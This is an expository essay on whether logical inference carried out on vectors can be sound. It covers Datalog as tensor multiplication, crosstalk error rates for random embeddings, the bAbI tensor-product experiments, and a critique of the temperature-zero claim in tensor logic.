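# Whether logical reasoning over learned embeddings can be sound

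## What soundness means when facts and rules become vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a person, a word, a relation or anything else a program handles. Programs usually learn these numbers from data, adjusting them to improve at some task, such as predicting the next word or a missing entry in a database. Logical reasoning instead applies rules to statements in a fixed notation to derive further statements. For many systems of rules, logicians have proved that the derived statements follow from the original ones. Since the 1980s researchers have tried to run this kind of reasoning directly on vectors, hoping to keep that guarantee and gain the ability to learn. Whether they can have both depends on what "follows" means, and researchers use the word "soundness" for at least three different things.

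### Facts, rules and forward chaining

Most of the work discussed below uses Datalog, a small logical language that also serves as a query language for databases. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, a proposal for a programming language that merges neural networks with logic, gives a compact account of it. A Datalog fact names a relation and the objects that stand in it, so that Parent(Alice, Bob) means that Alice is a parent of Bob. A rule is an if-then statement with variables in place of names:

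Grandparent(x, z) ← Parent(x, y), Parent(y, z)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and", so x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of some y and y is a parent of z. Datalog has no function symbols, so a rule cannot build a new object, such as "the eldest child of x", from an old one. A knowledge graph is a large collection of facts about pairs of things, each of the form (entity, relation, entity).

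Forward chaining finds what a set of facts and rules implies by applying every rule to the known facts, adding any new results, and repeating until nothing new appears. Suppose the facts are Parent(Alice, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Charlie), and there are two rules: every parent is an ancestor, and if x is an ancestor of y and y is a parent of z, then x is an ancestor of z. The first round adds Ancestor(Alice, Bob) and Ancestor(Bob, Charlie), and the second adds Ancestor(Alice, Charlie). The third adds nothing, so the process stops with five facts, which form the deductive closure. Forward chaining in Datalog always reaches the closure because the rules cannot introduce new people, and the three people here can form only nine ordered pairs.

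An inference procedure is sound if it concludes only what follows from the given facts and rules, and complete if it concludes everything that follows. Forward chaining in Datalog is both. Neither property is much use alone, since a procedure that never concludes anything is sound, and one that declares every possible fact true is complete.

The grandparent and ancestor rules are closed path rules, whose conditions trace a chain from the first object to the last. *Project Auto-World* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for neural reasoners, points out that if every rule has this shape, a fact follows exactly when some path through the knowledge graph is enough to derive it. Methods that only search along paths can do well on such rules and still fail on others.

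### A rule as a multiplication of tables

The grandparent rule also has an exact arithmetical form. Write the Parent relation as a table with a row and a column for each person, and put a 1 wherever the person in the row is a parent of the person in the column:

| Parent | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now multiply this table by itself, using ordinary matrix multiplication. The entry for (Alice, Charlie) in the product comes from running along Alice's row and down Charlie's column, multiplying the matching numbers and adding up: 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. The middle term is the one that matters, and it corresponds to Bob. Alice is a parent of Bob (1), Bob is a parent of Charlie (1), and the product is 1. Every other entry works out to 0:

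| Grandparent | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charlie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So Alice is a grandparent of Charlie and nobody else is a grandparent of anyone, which is what the rule implies. In general, the product must also go through a step function, which turns every positive number into 1 and leaves 0 alone, because the product counts routes and a rule requires only that one exists. For example, if two first cousins have a child, that child has a great-grandparent by two lines of descent, and multiplying three copies of the Parent table gives a 2 in that cell. Domingos states the general result that a Datalog rule is a sum of products over tables of zeros and ones, followed by a step function. Relations with three or more arguments need tables with more than two dimensions (tensors), but the arithmetic is the same. Forward chaining can also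 be done this way. The Ancestor table starts as a copy of Parent, and each round multiplies it by Parent, adds Parent and applies the step function, until the table stops changing.

The reason this is exact becomes visible once each person has a vector. Let Alice be a = [1, 0, 0], Bob b = [0, 1, 0] and Charlie c = [0, 0, 1]. Computer scientists call these one-hot vectors. Write abᵀ for the table that results from multiplying every entry of a by every entry of b; it has a single 1, in Alice's row and Bob's column. The Parent table is then abᵀ + bcᵀ, one term per fact, and its product with itself has four terms:

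(b·a) abᵀ + (b·b) acᵀ + (c·a) bbᵀ + (c·b) bcᵀ

The dot product b·a is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each person's one-hot vector has its 1 in a different position, so its dot product with itself is 1 and with any other person's vector is 0. Only the term acᵀ remains, which represents the fact that Alice is a grandparent of Charlie. The other three terms would have made Alice a grandparent of Bob, Bob a grandparent of himself, and Bob a grandparent of Charlie.

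This kind of exactness is not unusual in neural networks. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) note in their survey *Neural-Symbolic Computing* that a network with suitably constrained weights can exactly reproduce modus ponens (the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B"). They also note that one-hot vectors are the usual way to represent individual objects in this field.

One-hot encoding needs one dimension per object, so a knowledge graph with a million entities needs vectors a million numbers long and a table of a trillion cells for each relation. Storage is the smaller problem, since nearly all the cells hold 0 and a database can list only the 1s. The bigger problem is that one-hot vectors carry no information about the things they represent. The dot product of any two different people's vectors is 0, whether they are twins or strangers, so nothing learned about one person applies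 to another.

### What learned vectors add

Learned embeddings are much shorter than one-hot vectors, often a few hundred numbers for a vocabulary of many thousands, and they place similar things near each other. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) illustrates the advantage with a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If each animal has its own unit, as in the one-hot scheme, the new fact changes nothing for gorillas unless the designer builds in some extra mechanism. If each animal is a pattern spread over many shared units, training on chimpanzees changes connections that gorillas also use, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. Learning that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions can then lower that estimate, as the network comes to treat the taste as more specific to chimpanzees.

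That is sensible, but it is not deduction, because a fact about chimpanzees implies nothing about gorillas. Adding a fact also never removes a Datalog conclusion, since the deductive closure can only grow.

In the same year, Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network that learned the vectors from statements about 24 people in two family trees. The hope was that it would find useful features. For example, some units might come to represent whether a person is old, and others might link the ages of spouses. If such a network has learned enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too. This is a good guess for most couples, but it isn't guaranteed to be true, since Jane may have married a man of thirty.

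Hinton and colleagues pointed out that storing items as patterns at right angles to each other prevents interference between them but also eliminates automatic generalization. In the family example, suppose that training has drawn Bob and Charlie together, perhaps because they share an employer and a home town, so that Charlie's vector is now [0, 0.6, 0.8] while Alice's and Bob's are unchanged. The dot product of Bob's and Charlie's vectors has risen from 0 to 0.6, so when the grandparent rule is applied as before, the unwanted term bcᵀ survives with weight 0.6. To read a fact off the result, one multiplies the table by the vectors of the two people in question. "Alice is a grandparent of Charlie" correctly scores 1, but the false statements "Bob is a grandparent of Charlie" and "Alice is a grandparent of Bob" each score 0.6.

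A system that counts every score above 0.5 as true will accept all three statements, including two that do not follow from the facts and rules. The error appears even before the rule is applied, because "Alice is a parent of Charlie" already scores 0.6 in the Parent table. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the two unsupported statements here, but it would also fail if the similarity between Bob and Charlie rose above 0.7.

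Many uses of learned embeddings don't require soundness. Knowledge graphs are usually incomplete, and *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard task for embeddings as extending such a graph with the missing facts. Those facts need not follow from the recorded ones, and a strictly sound procedure would be of little help in finding those that don't. The conflict arises when someone wants to use the same vectors both to guess missing facts and to reason with a guarantee of soundness.

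### The challenge from Fodor and Pylyshyn

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple linked units. Their main argument was that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can infer P from "P and Q". A symbolic system has this property because both inferences apply one operation to expressions of the same form. In a network whose units are unstructured labels, the two inferences are separate connections, so the network could easily have one without the other.

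Fodor and Pylyshyn also asked what happens to inference if words shift their meaning slightly from one context to the next, as some connectionists held. Suppose turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. It follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because "slower than" is the same relation in both premises and is transitive. If the two relations are only similar, the inference needs a notion of similarity that guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, and Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of none. Requiring only that both relations be transitive is not enough. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" imply nothing about the relative speed of turtles and Ferraris.

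The multiplied Parent table passes this test because the same table enters the product twice. But it passes because it is a symbolic system written in numbers, and Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted from the start that networks could implement such systems. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) describes the challenge as explaining systematicity without merely implementing a classical architecture, and finds it generally unclear whether the models proposed since then had met it.

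Paul Smolensky reports that he began work on one of those models in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives a general way to store a structured object as a sum of products of vectors, of which abᵀ + bcᵀ is a simple case. It shows that the parts can be recovered exactly as long as the structure stays within the network's capacity, which answers the complaint that network representations have no parts. Smolensky deliberately left inference largely open, because he thought a network that merely implemented symbolic rules would be as brittle as the symbolic systems it copied, and he wanted processing to keep relying on many soft constraints at once.

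*Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics* (Grefenstette, 2013) uses tensors to simulate exactly all of predicate logic except quantifiers, the words "all" and "some". "True" is the vector [1, 0] and "false" is [0, 1]. Objects are one-hot vectors, and a property is a matrix with two rows. If the objects are John, Chris and Tom, and only John and Chris are mathematicians, the matrix for "is a mathematician" has the rows [1, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. Multiplying it by John's vector, [1, 0, 0], gives [1, 0], or true. Negation is a matrix that swaps the two truth values, and "and", "or" and "if-then" are 2×2×2 tensors.

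Multiplication alone is not enough for quantifiers. Grefenstette tests "some" by checking whether the vector for a set has any non-zero entry, and "all Xs are Ys" by checking whether taking the smaller of the X and Y entries in each position gives back X. Neither test is linear. Doubling the vector of an empty set leaves it unchanged, so the verdict stays the same, whereas a linear function would have to double its output. The grandparent rule contains an implicit "some" (there is some y between x and z), which the step function handles with a non-linear test.

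Grefenstette's construction starts from one-hot objects, but the paper acknowledges that the vectors in most language models of the time did not represent logical objects cleanly. It suggests either using similarity between vectors to infer a clean set of objects and predicates and then reasoning exactly over those, or looking for logical operations that work directly on the messy vectors. Later work has tried both.

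### Three questions under one word

Papers on the soundness of such systems answer one of three questions, and the answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

Domingos defines a Datalog procedure as sound if every conclusion it draws from a fixed set of facts and rules is in their deductive closure, the set of all facts that follow from them. In the example with similar vectors for Bob and Charlie, "Bob is a grandparent of Charlie" is outside the closure, so the procedure that concludes it is unsound, however well it might do on average.

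Soundness can mean that an embedding, as an arrangement of vectors and regions, represents a rule base without adding to it, whether or not any inference takes place. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) defines the term for embeddings in which a category such as "doctor" is a region of space. A method is sound if, whenever it can produce an embedding that makes every statement in a knowledge base true, the knowledge base is free of contradiction. Some methods fail even this modest requirement. ELEm, published in 2019, represents both categories and individuals as balls. Given the contradictory statements "nothing is a unicorn" and "Ursula is a unicorn", it can satisfy both by shrinking the two balls to radius zero, because an empty ball lies inside an empty ball. A later method, BoxEL, avoids the problem by making each individual a point, which cannot be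 empty.

Bourgaux and colleagues define two properties, entailment closure and faithfulness, that are closer to what most readers would expect soundness to mean. Suppose the knowledge base states that every surgeon is a doctor and that Alice is a surgeon. Entailment closure requires that Alice's point also lie in the region for doctors. Strong faithfulness requires that the embedding satisfy only what the knowledge base entails, so Alice's point must stay out of the region for pilots. Weak faithfulness would let it in, since being a pilot contradicts nothing in the knowledge base. Bourgaux and colleagues also distinguish ability from guarantee for each property. A method has the ability if some embedding with the property exists, and the guarantee only if every embedding that satisfies the knowledge base has the property. Training finds one embedding among many, so a proof of ability doesn't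 show that the trained embedding will have the property.

Morris and colleagues call a rule sound for a trained network if, on every possible dataset, the network predicts every fact that the rule derives. The rule is complete for the network if, on every possible dataset, it derives every fact that the network predicts. More recent papers use the same definition, including *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) and *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Soundness is a demanding standard because it covers datasets nobody has tried. Rules extracted from two well-known systems, Neural-LP and DRUM, were neither sound nor complete. On some data they derived facts that the network did not predict, and they also missed facts that it did predict.

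This last usage reverses the usual test. In Datalog, a procedure is judged against the rules, but when the aim is to explain a network, the rules are judged against the network. A rule is then unsound if the network's predictions don't match it. If a badly trained network predicted "x is a parent of y" for every pair of neighbours, the rule "if x and y are neighbours, x is a parent of y" would be sound, even though it is false of real families.

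*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) does both checks in sequence for a network that learned which points of a graph lie within six steps of each other. It extracts a formula from the trained network, then proves that the formula agrees, in both directions, with the intended relation on every finite graph in the declared domain. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, which computers only approximate. It also applies to the finished circuit and gives little information about training, which succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts in the main runs.

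None of these properties guarantees that a conclusion is true. Textbooks on argument often reserve "sound" for an argument with true premises, but a sound inference procedure guarantees only that its conclusions follow from the facts it starts with. If Bob is recorded as Charlie's parent but the two are unrelated, forward chaining will still derive the false conclusion that Alice is Charlie's grandparent. This matters especially for learned systems, because a learned model often supplies the facts as well. If the model gets each Parent fact right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, both premises of a grandparent conclusion will be right only about 90% of the time, even if the rule is applied without error.

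## Error probabilities when the vectors are random

One-hot vectors make rule application exact because any two of them are perpendicular, but a space of D dimensions has room for only D perpendicular vectors. It has room for far more nearly perpendicular vectors, and the easiest way to find them is to pick directions at random. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) note in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* that two random vectors in 10,000 dimensions almost certainly meet at an angle between 85 and 95 degrees. A random vector carries as little information about its object as a one-hot vector does, so its only advantage is that it can be shorter. Because random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, applying a rule to them can produce errors, with a probability that can be calculated.

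### A set stored in one vector

Each object has its own random vector of length 1. A set is stored as the sum of its members' vectors, called a superposition, which has D entries however many members there are. The dot product of Alice's vector with this sum tests whether she is a member. If she is one of the N members, her own vector contributes exactly 1 and the other N − 1 contribute small positive or negative numbers. If not, all N contributions are small. Domingos puts the threshold halfway, at ½.

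The crosstalk is the sum of the small contributions. A unit vector's squared entries sum to 1, and all directions are equally likely for a random one, so the square of its component along any given direction averages 1/D. The dot product of two random unit vectors therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/D. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum of N terms has variance N/D and standard deviation √(N/D), the figure Domingos states.

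For a set of 100 members in 10,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the threshold is five standard deviations above 0. A normally distributed score reaches it about 3 times in 10 million. In 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations above 0, so an outsider passes about 6 times in 100.

Three in 10 million sounds negligible, but a database answers many questions. Suppose there are a million people and 10,000 such sets, and someone tests every person against every set, which makes 10 billion questions:

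| Dimensions | Standard deviation of crosstalk | Chance that an outsider passes | Expected false members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 6 in 100 | about 570 million |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 3 in 10 million | about 2,900 |
| 20,000 | 0.07 | 8 in 10 trillion | about 0.008 |

Doubling the dimension D from 10,000 to 20,000 reduces the expected number of errors from thousands to practically none. The error rate falls roughly exponentially as D grows, so a moderately larger D is enough to handle many more questions.

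Domingos likens this scheme to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure from 1970 for testing set membership. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) describes Bloom filters in the same vector terms. Each object gets a random vector that is mostly 0s with a few 1s, and a set is the sum of its members' vectors with every entry capped at 1. An object passes the test if the capped sum has a 1 wherever the object's vector does. Adding members can only turn 0s into 1s, so a stored object always passes and every error is a false acceptance. In the terms of the previous section, a Bloom filter is complete but not sound. A sum of random unit vectors can also wrongly reject a member, because negative crosstalk can pull the member's score below ½.

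### A relation as a sum of products

Smolensky's tensor product representations, such as the earlier sum abᵀ + bcᵀ, can be built from random vectors as well as one-hot ones. Each fact is then a D × D table. Multiplying the sum of these tables on both sides by two people's vectors looks up the fact about them. Domingos restates the construction as a tensor equation and notes that relation names can have vectors too, so a whole database fits into one three-way tensor.

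Each stored fact contributes a product of two dot products to the score, one for each argument. The fact in question, if it is there, contributes 1 × 1. A fact that has neither argument in common with the query contributes the product of two small random numbers, with variance 1/D². A fact that shares one argument contributes 1 times a small random number, with variance 1/D. If the relation contains n facts other than the one in question, and k of them share an argument with the query, the variance of the crosstalk is about

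k/D + (n − k)/D²

In 10,000 dimensions, one fact that shares an argument with the query adds as much variance as 10,000 facts that don't. This matters because real knowledge graphs have hubs, which are entities that appear in many facts. Suppose the relation "is a citizen of" lists 10,000 citizens of France, and the query is whether Alice, who is not one of them, is a citizen of France. All 10,000 facts share the argument France with the query, so the variance is about 1. The threshold is then only half a standard deviation away, and the false fact about Alice passes about 3 times in 10. A million facts about other countries would add only 0.01 to the variance. An error rate averaged over the whole database would not show this problem, since most queries do not involve a hub.

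Smolensky (1987) wrote that the representation "saturates gracefully" as structures grow. Scores become gradually noisier, and there is no size at which retrieval suddenly fails. This is useful in a model of memory, but it is a drawback when soundness is required, because nothing marks the point at which the first false answer appears.

### Applying a rule twice

When the grandparent rule multiplies the Parent table by itself, two facts whose middle people differ still contribute a term, because the term's weight is now small instead of 0. With 100,000 facts, the multiplication adds up 10 billion pairs. *Implementing Tensor Logic* answers multi-step queries by chaining relation matrices in this way, so the noise from each multiplication carries into the next.

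The noise therefore grows with each step. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) tests truth only at the end of such a chain, by comparing the final vector with every entity's vector.

A register of 50,000 people, nearly all with two recorded parents and two recorded children, contains about 100,000 Parent facts. If it is stored in 20,000 dimensions, the same kind of variance calculation gives the score of a false Parent fact a standard deviation of about 0.02, that of a false Grandparent fact about 0.06, and that of a false great-grandparent fact about 0.15. Each multiplication raises the variance roughly sevenfold because it combines the noise already in the table with every Parent fact again. A false great-grandparent fact then passes the threshold about 6 times in 10,000. Over the 2.5 billion pairs of people in the register, that gives about 1.5 million false facts, compared with about 400,000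 true ones.

Domingos's remedy is to extract, threshold and re-embed the derived tables at intervals, or even after every rule application. Extracting computes the score of every pair of people, thresholding turns each score into 1 or 0, and re-embedding builds a new sum from the facts that passed. In the register, the noise in the Grandparent scores is so far below ½ that the thresholded table is almost certainly correct in every cell. Using the re-embedded table in the next multiplication reduces the standard deviation of a false great-grandparent score from 0.15 to about 0.08, and the expected number of false facts from 1.5 million to about one.

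Re-embedding removes noise that stayed below the threshold, but it makes an error that crossed the threshold worse, because it stores the false fact at full weight and later rules treat it as true. The whole run is therefore sound only if no false fact crosses the threshold at any step. The chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so this bound grows with the length of the derivation, but the noise no longer compounds.

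Extraction also requires computing all 2.5 billion cells of the table that the vectors were meant to replace, and thresholding serves the same purpose as the step function in exact Datalog. When the results are re-embedded after every rule, the procedure is essentially forward chaining with compressed, slightly unreliable storage.

### How many dimensions are enough

A D × D table holds 100 million numbers when D is 10,000. Vector symbolic architectures avoid it by combining two vectors into a third of the same length, for example by multiplying them entry by entry. Schlegel and colleagues compare eleven such systems. Every stored pair then adds 1/D to the variance, whether or not it shares an argument with the query. Entry-by-entry multiplication also gives the same result in either order, so however large D is, it cannot distinguish "Alice is a parent of Bob" from "Bob is a parent of Alice"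 unless the designer first shuffles the entries of one argument or uses a similar device.

Clarkson and colleagues prove bounds on the dimension that suffices for several of these systems. Suppose a program uses random vectors with entries of +1 and −1 to compare M pairs of sets, and the product of the two set sizes in each pair is at most N. Then a dimension of order N log(M/δ) is enough to get the size of every overlap exactly right, after rounding, with probability at least 1 − δ. In a membership test, one of the sets has a single member, so the sufficient dimension grows in proportion to the size of the other set but only with the logarithm of the number of questions, in line with the table above. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how D should scale but not what value to use.

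Some systems round every entry of a sum back to +1 or −1. Clarkson and colleagues show that doing this after each addition is harmful. If a program adds r vectors one at a time and rounds each time, an entry of the result agrees with the first vector with probability 1/2 + 1/2ʳ, which is only 50.1% for ten vectors. Rounding a vector's entries destroys information about what it stores, whereas Domingos's procedure rounds the truth values of facts, which should be 0 or 1 anyway.

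For actual numbers, Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, ran simulations. They added up 20 random vectors of +1s and −1s, generated 1,000 others, and ranked all of them by their dot product with the sum. With 350 dimensions, 18 of the top 20 were stored vectors on average. With 900 dimensions, all 20 stored vectors outranked all 1,000 others in 98% of runs. For 100 stored vectors among 100,000 others, the corresponding figures were 2,500 and 7,000 dimensions. They also derived a formula for the chance of a perfect ranking, with S stored vectors and N others:

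1 − N·S·T(√(D/(2S − 1)))

T(x) is the probability that a normal variable is at least x standard deviations above its mean. The term 2S − 1 appears because a stored vector's score contains S − 1 noise terms and an outsider's contains S. The formula gives 899 and 6,927 dimensions for the two cases, which is very close to the simulations. For 1,000 vectors among a million, it gives 90,000 dimensions.

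Ranking is an easier test than the one a reasoning program faces, because the number of items to take from the top is given, whereas nobody knows in advance how many facts follow from a database. If a program in the 900-dimensional case instead accepted every score above ½, it would admit at least one outsider in about a third of runs.

*A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) proves that if the dot product of every two objects' unit vectors is below 1/(2s), the threshold of ½ gives the right answer with certainty for every object and every set of up to s members. This holds because at most s unwanted terms, each below 1/(2s), add up to less than ½. Anyone can check the condition by computing all the dot products, whatever the source of the vectors.

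The condition in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* is strict, however. For sets of 100, it requires dot products below 0.005, but random vectors in 10,000 dimensions typically have dot products of around 0.01. A list of 1,000 random vectors would need nearly a million dimensions to meet the condition. It is this strict because the theorem covers every set, even one whose 100 members all have positive dot products with the query, while the probability calculation relies on positive and negative terms cancelling. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) replaces random vectors with vectors from coding theory. Its algorithm is guaranteed to recover the members of a sum as long as any added noise stays within stated limits.

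### Inference over tensor products in the bAbI tasks

The most detailed demonstration of reasoning with tensor products uses bAbI, a Facebook collection of short synthetic stories with questions in twenty categories. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) gives the theory, and *Reasoning in Vector Space* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2015) describes the implementation. The theory assumes that the vectors for all symbols are perpendicular and of length 1, so there is no crosstalk. The vectors can have many non-zero entries, because exactness depends on the angles between them.

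In one story, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple. The question is where the apple was before the kitchen. Each statement becomes a product of four vectors, such as "is at", "apple", "John" and "time 1", and the knowledge base is the sum of these products. Multiplying the sum by any three of a statement's vectors leaves the fourth, provided only one stored fact matches those three.

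The program needs two rules. Under persistence, whatever is somewhere at one time is still there at the next. Under transitivity, if x is at y and y is at z at the same time, then x is at z. At time 2, persistence gives "the apple is at John", the new sentence gives "John is at the office", and transitivity gives "the apple is at the office". To apply transitivity, the program multiplies the knowledge base by itself, which pairs every fact with every other. Pairs from different times drop out because the vectors for the two times are perpendicular, and so do pairs whose middle terms differ. At time 3, the same steps put the apple in the kitchen. When John drops it, the program subtracts the vector for "the apple is at John", which cancels the copy that persistence carried forward. The apple then stays in the kitchen when John leaves, and the answer to the question is the office. Unlike in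 Datalog, a new sentence can make the program withdraw a conclusion.

Most bAbI categories involve only one relation, so Lee and colleagues drop the relation's vector and keep each statement in its own memory slot. Transitive inference is then matrix multiplication. If the football belongs to Mary (fmᵀ) and Mary is in the garden (mgᵀ), the product is fgᵀ, which represents the football being in the garden. To find Mary, the program multiplies Mary's vector by each stored matrix and takes the most recent result whose length is close to 1.

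The implementation answered every test question correctly in eighteen categories, and scored 99.8% and 99.5% in the other two. On path finding, where the program must work out a route between rooms, the previous best score that Lee and colleagues list was 36%. Smolensky and colleagues caution that the results are not directly comparable, because people programmed the implementation's inference steps, while the earlier systems had to learn theirs. Most of the stories also have no more than four actors, objects or places, so they hardly test crosstalk.

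Perpendicular vectors guarantee that the program carries out the rule it was given, whether or not that rule is valid. In one of the imperfect categories, the program must use induction. For example, Lily is a lion and Lily is green, so lions are green, so Brian the lion is green. The program gets "lions are green" by the same matrix multiplication that it uses for transitivity, but the inference is not sound, and the same story contains a yellow lion called Julius. Lee and colleagues trace the errors in this category to that ambiguity.

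### Why the guarantee does not extend to learned vectors

When the vectors are random, the guarantee limits the probability of error over the draw of the vectors, with the facts, rules and questions fixed beforehand. The chance that any answer is wrong is at most the sum of the chances for the individual questions, and it shrinks roughly exponentially as D increases. After the draw, the answers are deterministic, so a query that gets a wrong answer will get the same wrong answer every time unless the vectors are redrawn.

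The order matters because the calculation assumes that the vectors are independent of the facts and of each other. Clarkson and colleagues state a similar assumption in a theorem about Hopfield networks, a simple model of associative memory. The theorem allows errors in the input only if they are chosen before the random vectors are drawn or without knowledge of them.

Training deliberately breaks this assumption by adjusting the vectors in response to the facts and drawing similar objects together. If Bob's and Charlie's vectors have a dot product of 0.6 because the two men have much in common, adding dimensions will not reduce it. The errors also stop cancelling. With random vectors, about half the crosstalk terms are negative, so 100 stored items produce crosstalk of around 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions. If the items are all slightly similar to the query, with an average dot product of 0.005,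 their contributions add up to 0.5 and reach the threshold. At an average of 0.05, they add up to 5. Gallant and Okaywe accept that similar vectors are harder to tell apart, but argue that the similarity should help in practice, since it was the reason for choosing such vectors. That is reasonable for retrieving documents, but similarity does not help a program that must keep Bob's children separate from Charlie's.

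Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the corresponding condition for tensor logic, which they describe as exact when the embeddings are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1) and the set of objects is closed. Smolensky and colleagues offer a weaker condition, that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. Each object then gets a second vector for reading, whose dot product is 1 with the object's own vector and 0 with every other object's. In the earlier example, where Bob is [0, 1, 0] and Charlie is [0, 0.6, 0.8], Bob's reading vector is [0, 1, −0.75] and Charlie's is [0, 0, 1.25]. When every dot product uses the reading vectors, the three false conclusions from the previous section all score 0.

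This works for learned vectors as well as random ones, but it needs at least as many dimensions as objects, as one-hot vectors do. It also removes the overlap that training created between vectors, so nothing the program stores about Bob carries over to Charlie.

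## Learned vectors and the claim that they can reason deductively

Overlap between learned vectors lets a program apply facts about one object to a similar one, but it also produces false conclusions. Domingos argues that tensor logic can keep the benefit without the false conclusions, because a single setting moves a program from loose analogy to strict deduction. The formula in the paper does not produce strict deduction, and a corrected formula does so only by switching off the learned similarities.

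### One kind of equation

Every statement in tensor logic computes one table of numbers from others. The program multiplies matching entries of the tables on the right-hand side, adds up the products over every index missing from the left-hand side, and can then apply a function to each result. The grandparent rule has this form, with the step function as the final function. A layer of a neural network also has this form, since it multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a function to each sum. Domingos writes a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, in about a dozen such equations. On this account, a rule differs from a layer only in that its tables hold 0s and 1s instead of arbitrary numbers.

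Using only one kind of statement also makes learning simple. Training requires calculating how the program's error changes with each number it may adjust. Within one equation, leaving aside the function at the end, the derivative with respect to one table is the product of the other tables, so the calculation that trains a tensor logic program is itself a tensor logic program. By default, training adjusts every table that the programmer does not supply as data, and these can include the objects' vectors.

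### How similar objects borrow conclusions

After training, the dot products between all pairs of objects form the Gram matrix, which Domingos reads as a table of similarities. For one-hot vectors it is the identity matrix, with a 1 for each object paired with itself and 0 everywhere else. Learned vectors put other numbers in the remaining cells, and similar objects then "borrow" inferences from each other, as Domingos puts it. The score of a fact shows how this works:

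score of R(A, B) = sum, over all stored facts R(x, y), of Sim(x, A) × Sim(y, B)

Suppose the database records that Bob works at the mill, and Charlie's similarity to Bob is 0.6. "Charlie works at the mill" then scores 0.6. If the bakery's similarity to the mill is 0.5, "Charlie works at the bakery" scores 0.3, the product of the two similarities. When a rule chains facts together, one object can also stand in for another wherever two premises meet, so a conclusion from a chain of n premises involves n + 1 similarities. Further rules can use facts inferred from similarity, so the method does more than look up the most similar known case.

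### What temperature zero does in the formula

To control the borrowing, Domingos applies a sigmoid to the result of each equation:

σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

Domingos writes that setting the temperature T to 0 effectively turns the Gram matrix into the identity matrix and makes the reasoning "purely deductive", and that a program at a low enough temperature is "immune to hallucinations". Higher temperatures let inferences carry over between less and less similar objects. Each rule can have its own temperature, such as 0 for a mathematical truth and a higher value for a rule that gathers weak evidence.

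Language models also have a temperature, but it controls how randomly the model picks its next word. At 0 the model always picks the word it gives the highest probability, so its output can still be false. Domingos presents tensor logic as the remedy. In a December 2025 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pedro Domingos* (2025), he said that every large company using AI needs a mode in which the system is certain to follow the logic of the business, and that tensor logic offers one at temperature 0. He kept the passage and the formula in the version of the paper he submitted to a journal.

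The formula is easy to check. The table shows what the sigmoid does to different similarities as the temperature falls:

| Similarity | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (an object and itself) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0 |

To produce the identity matrix, the last column would need a 1 in the top row and 0 in all the others. Instead, lowering the temperature pushes every positive similarity up to 1, so an object that slightly resembles another counts as the same object, the opposite of what Domingos describes.

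In the family from the first section, where Bob and Charlie have a similarity of 0.6, the sigmoid at temperature 0 adds false conclusions. A threshold of ½ on the Grandparent scores accepted three facts, one of them true. The sigmoid gives a score of 1 to six of the nine possible facts, including that Charlie is a grandparent of Bob, which scored only 0.216 beforehand, and that Charlie is his own grandparent. The other three facts, in which somebody is a grandparent of Alice, score exactly ½.

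The Gram matrix therefore becomes the identity only if every two different objects have a negative similarity. In D dimensions, at most D + 1 vectors can meet that condition. A line allows two, pointing in opposite directions, and a plane allows three, for example at 120 degrees to each other.

The proof removes one vector and projects the others onto the space perpendicular to it. If all the vectors have length 1, projecting two of them subtracts from their dot product the product of their dot products with the removed vector. Both of those dot products are negative, so their product is positive, and subtracting it makes the pair's dot product even more negative. The remaining vectors therefore still have negative dot products with one another, in a space with one dimension fewer. Repeating the step until one dimension is left, where only two vectors fit, gives a maximum of D + 1 vectors.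 In 300 dimensions the maximum is 301 objects, one more than one-hot vectors allow.

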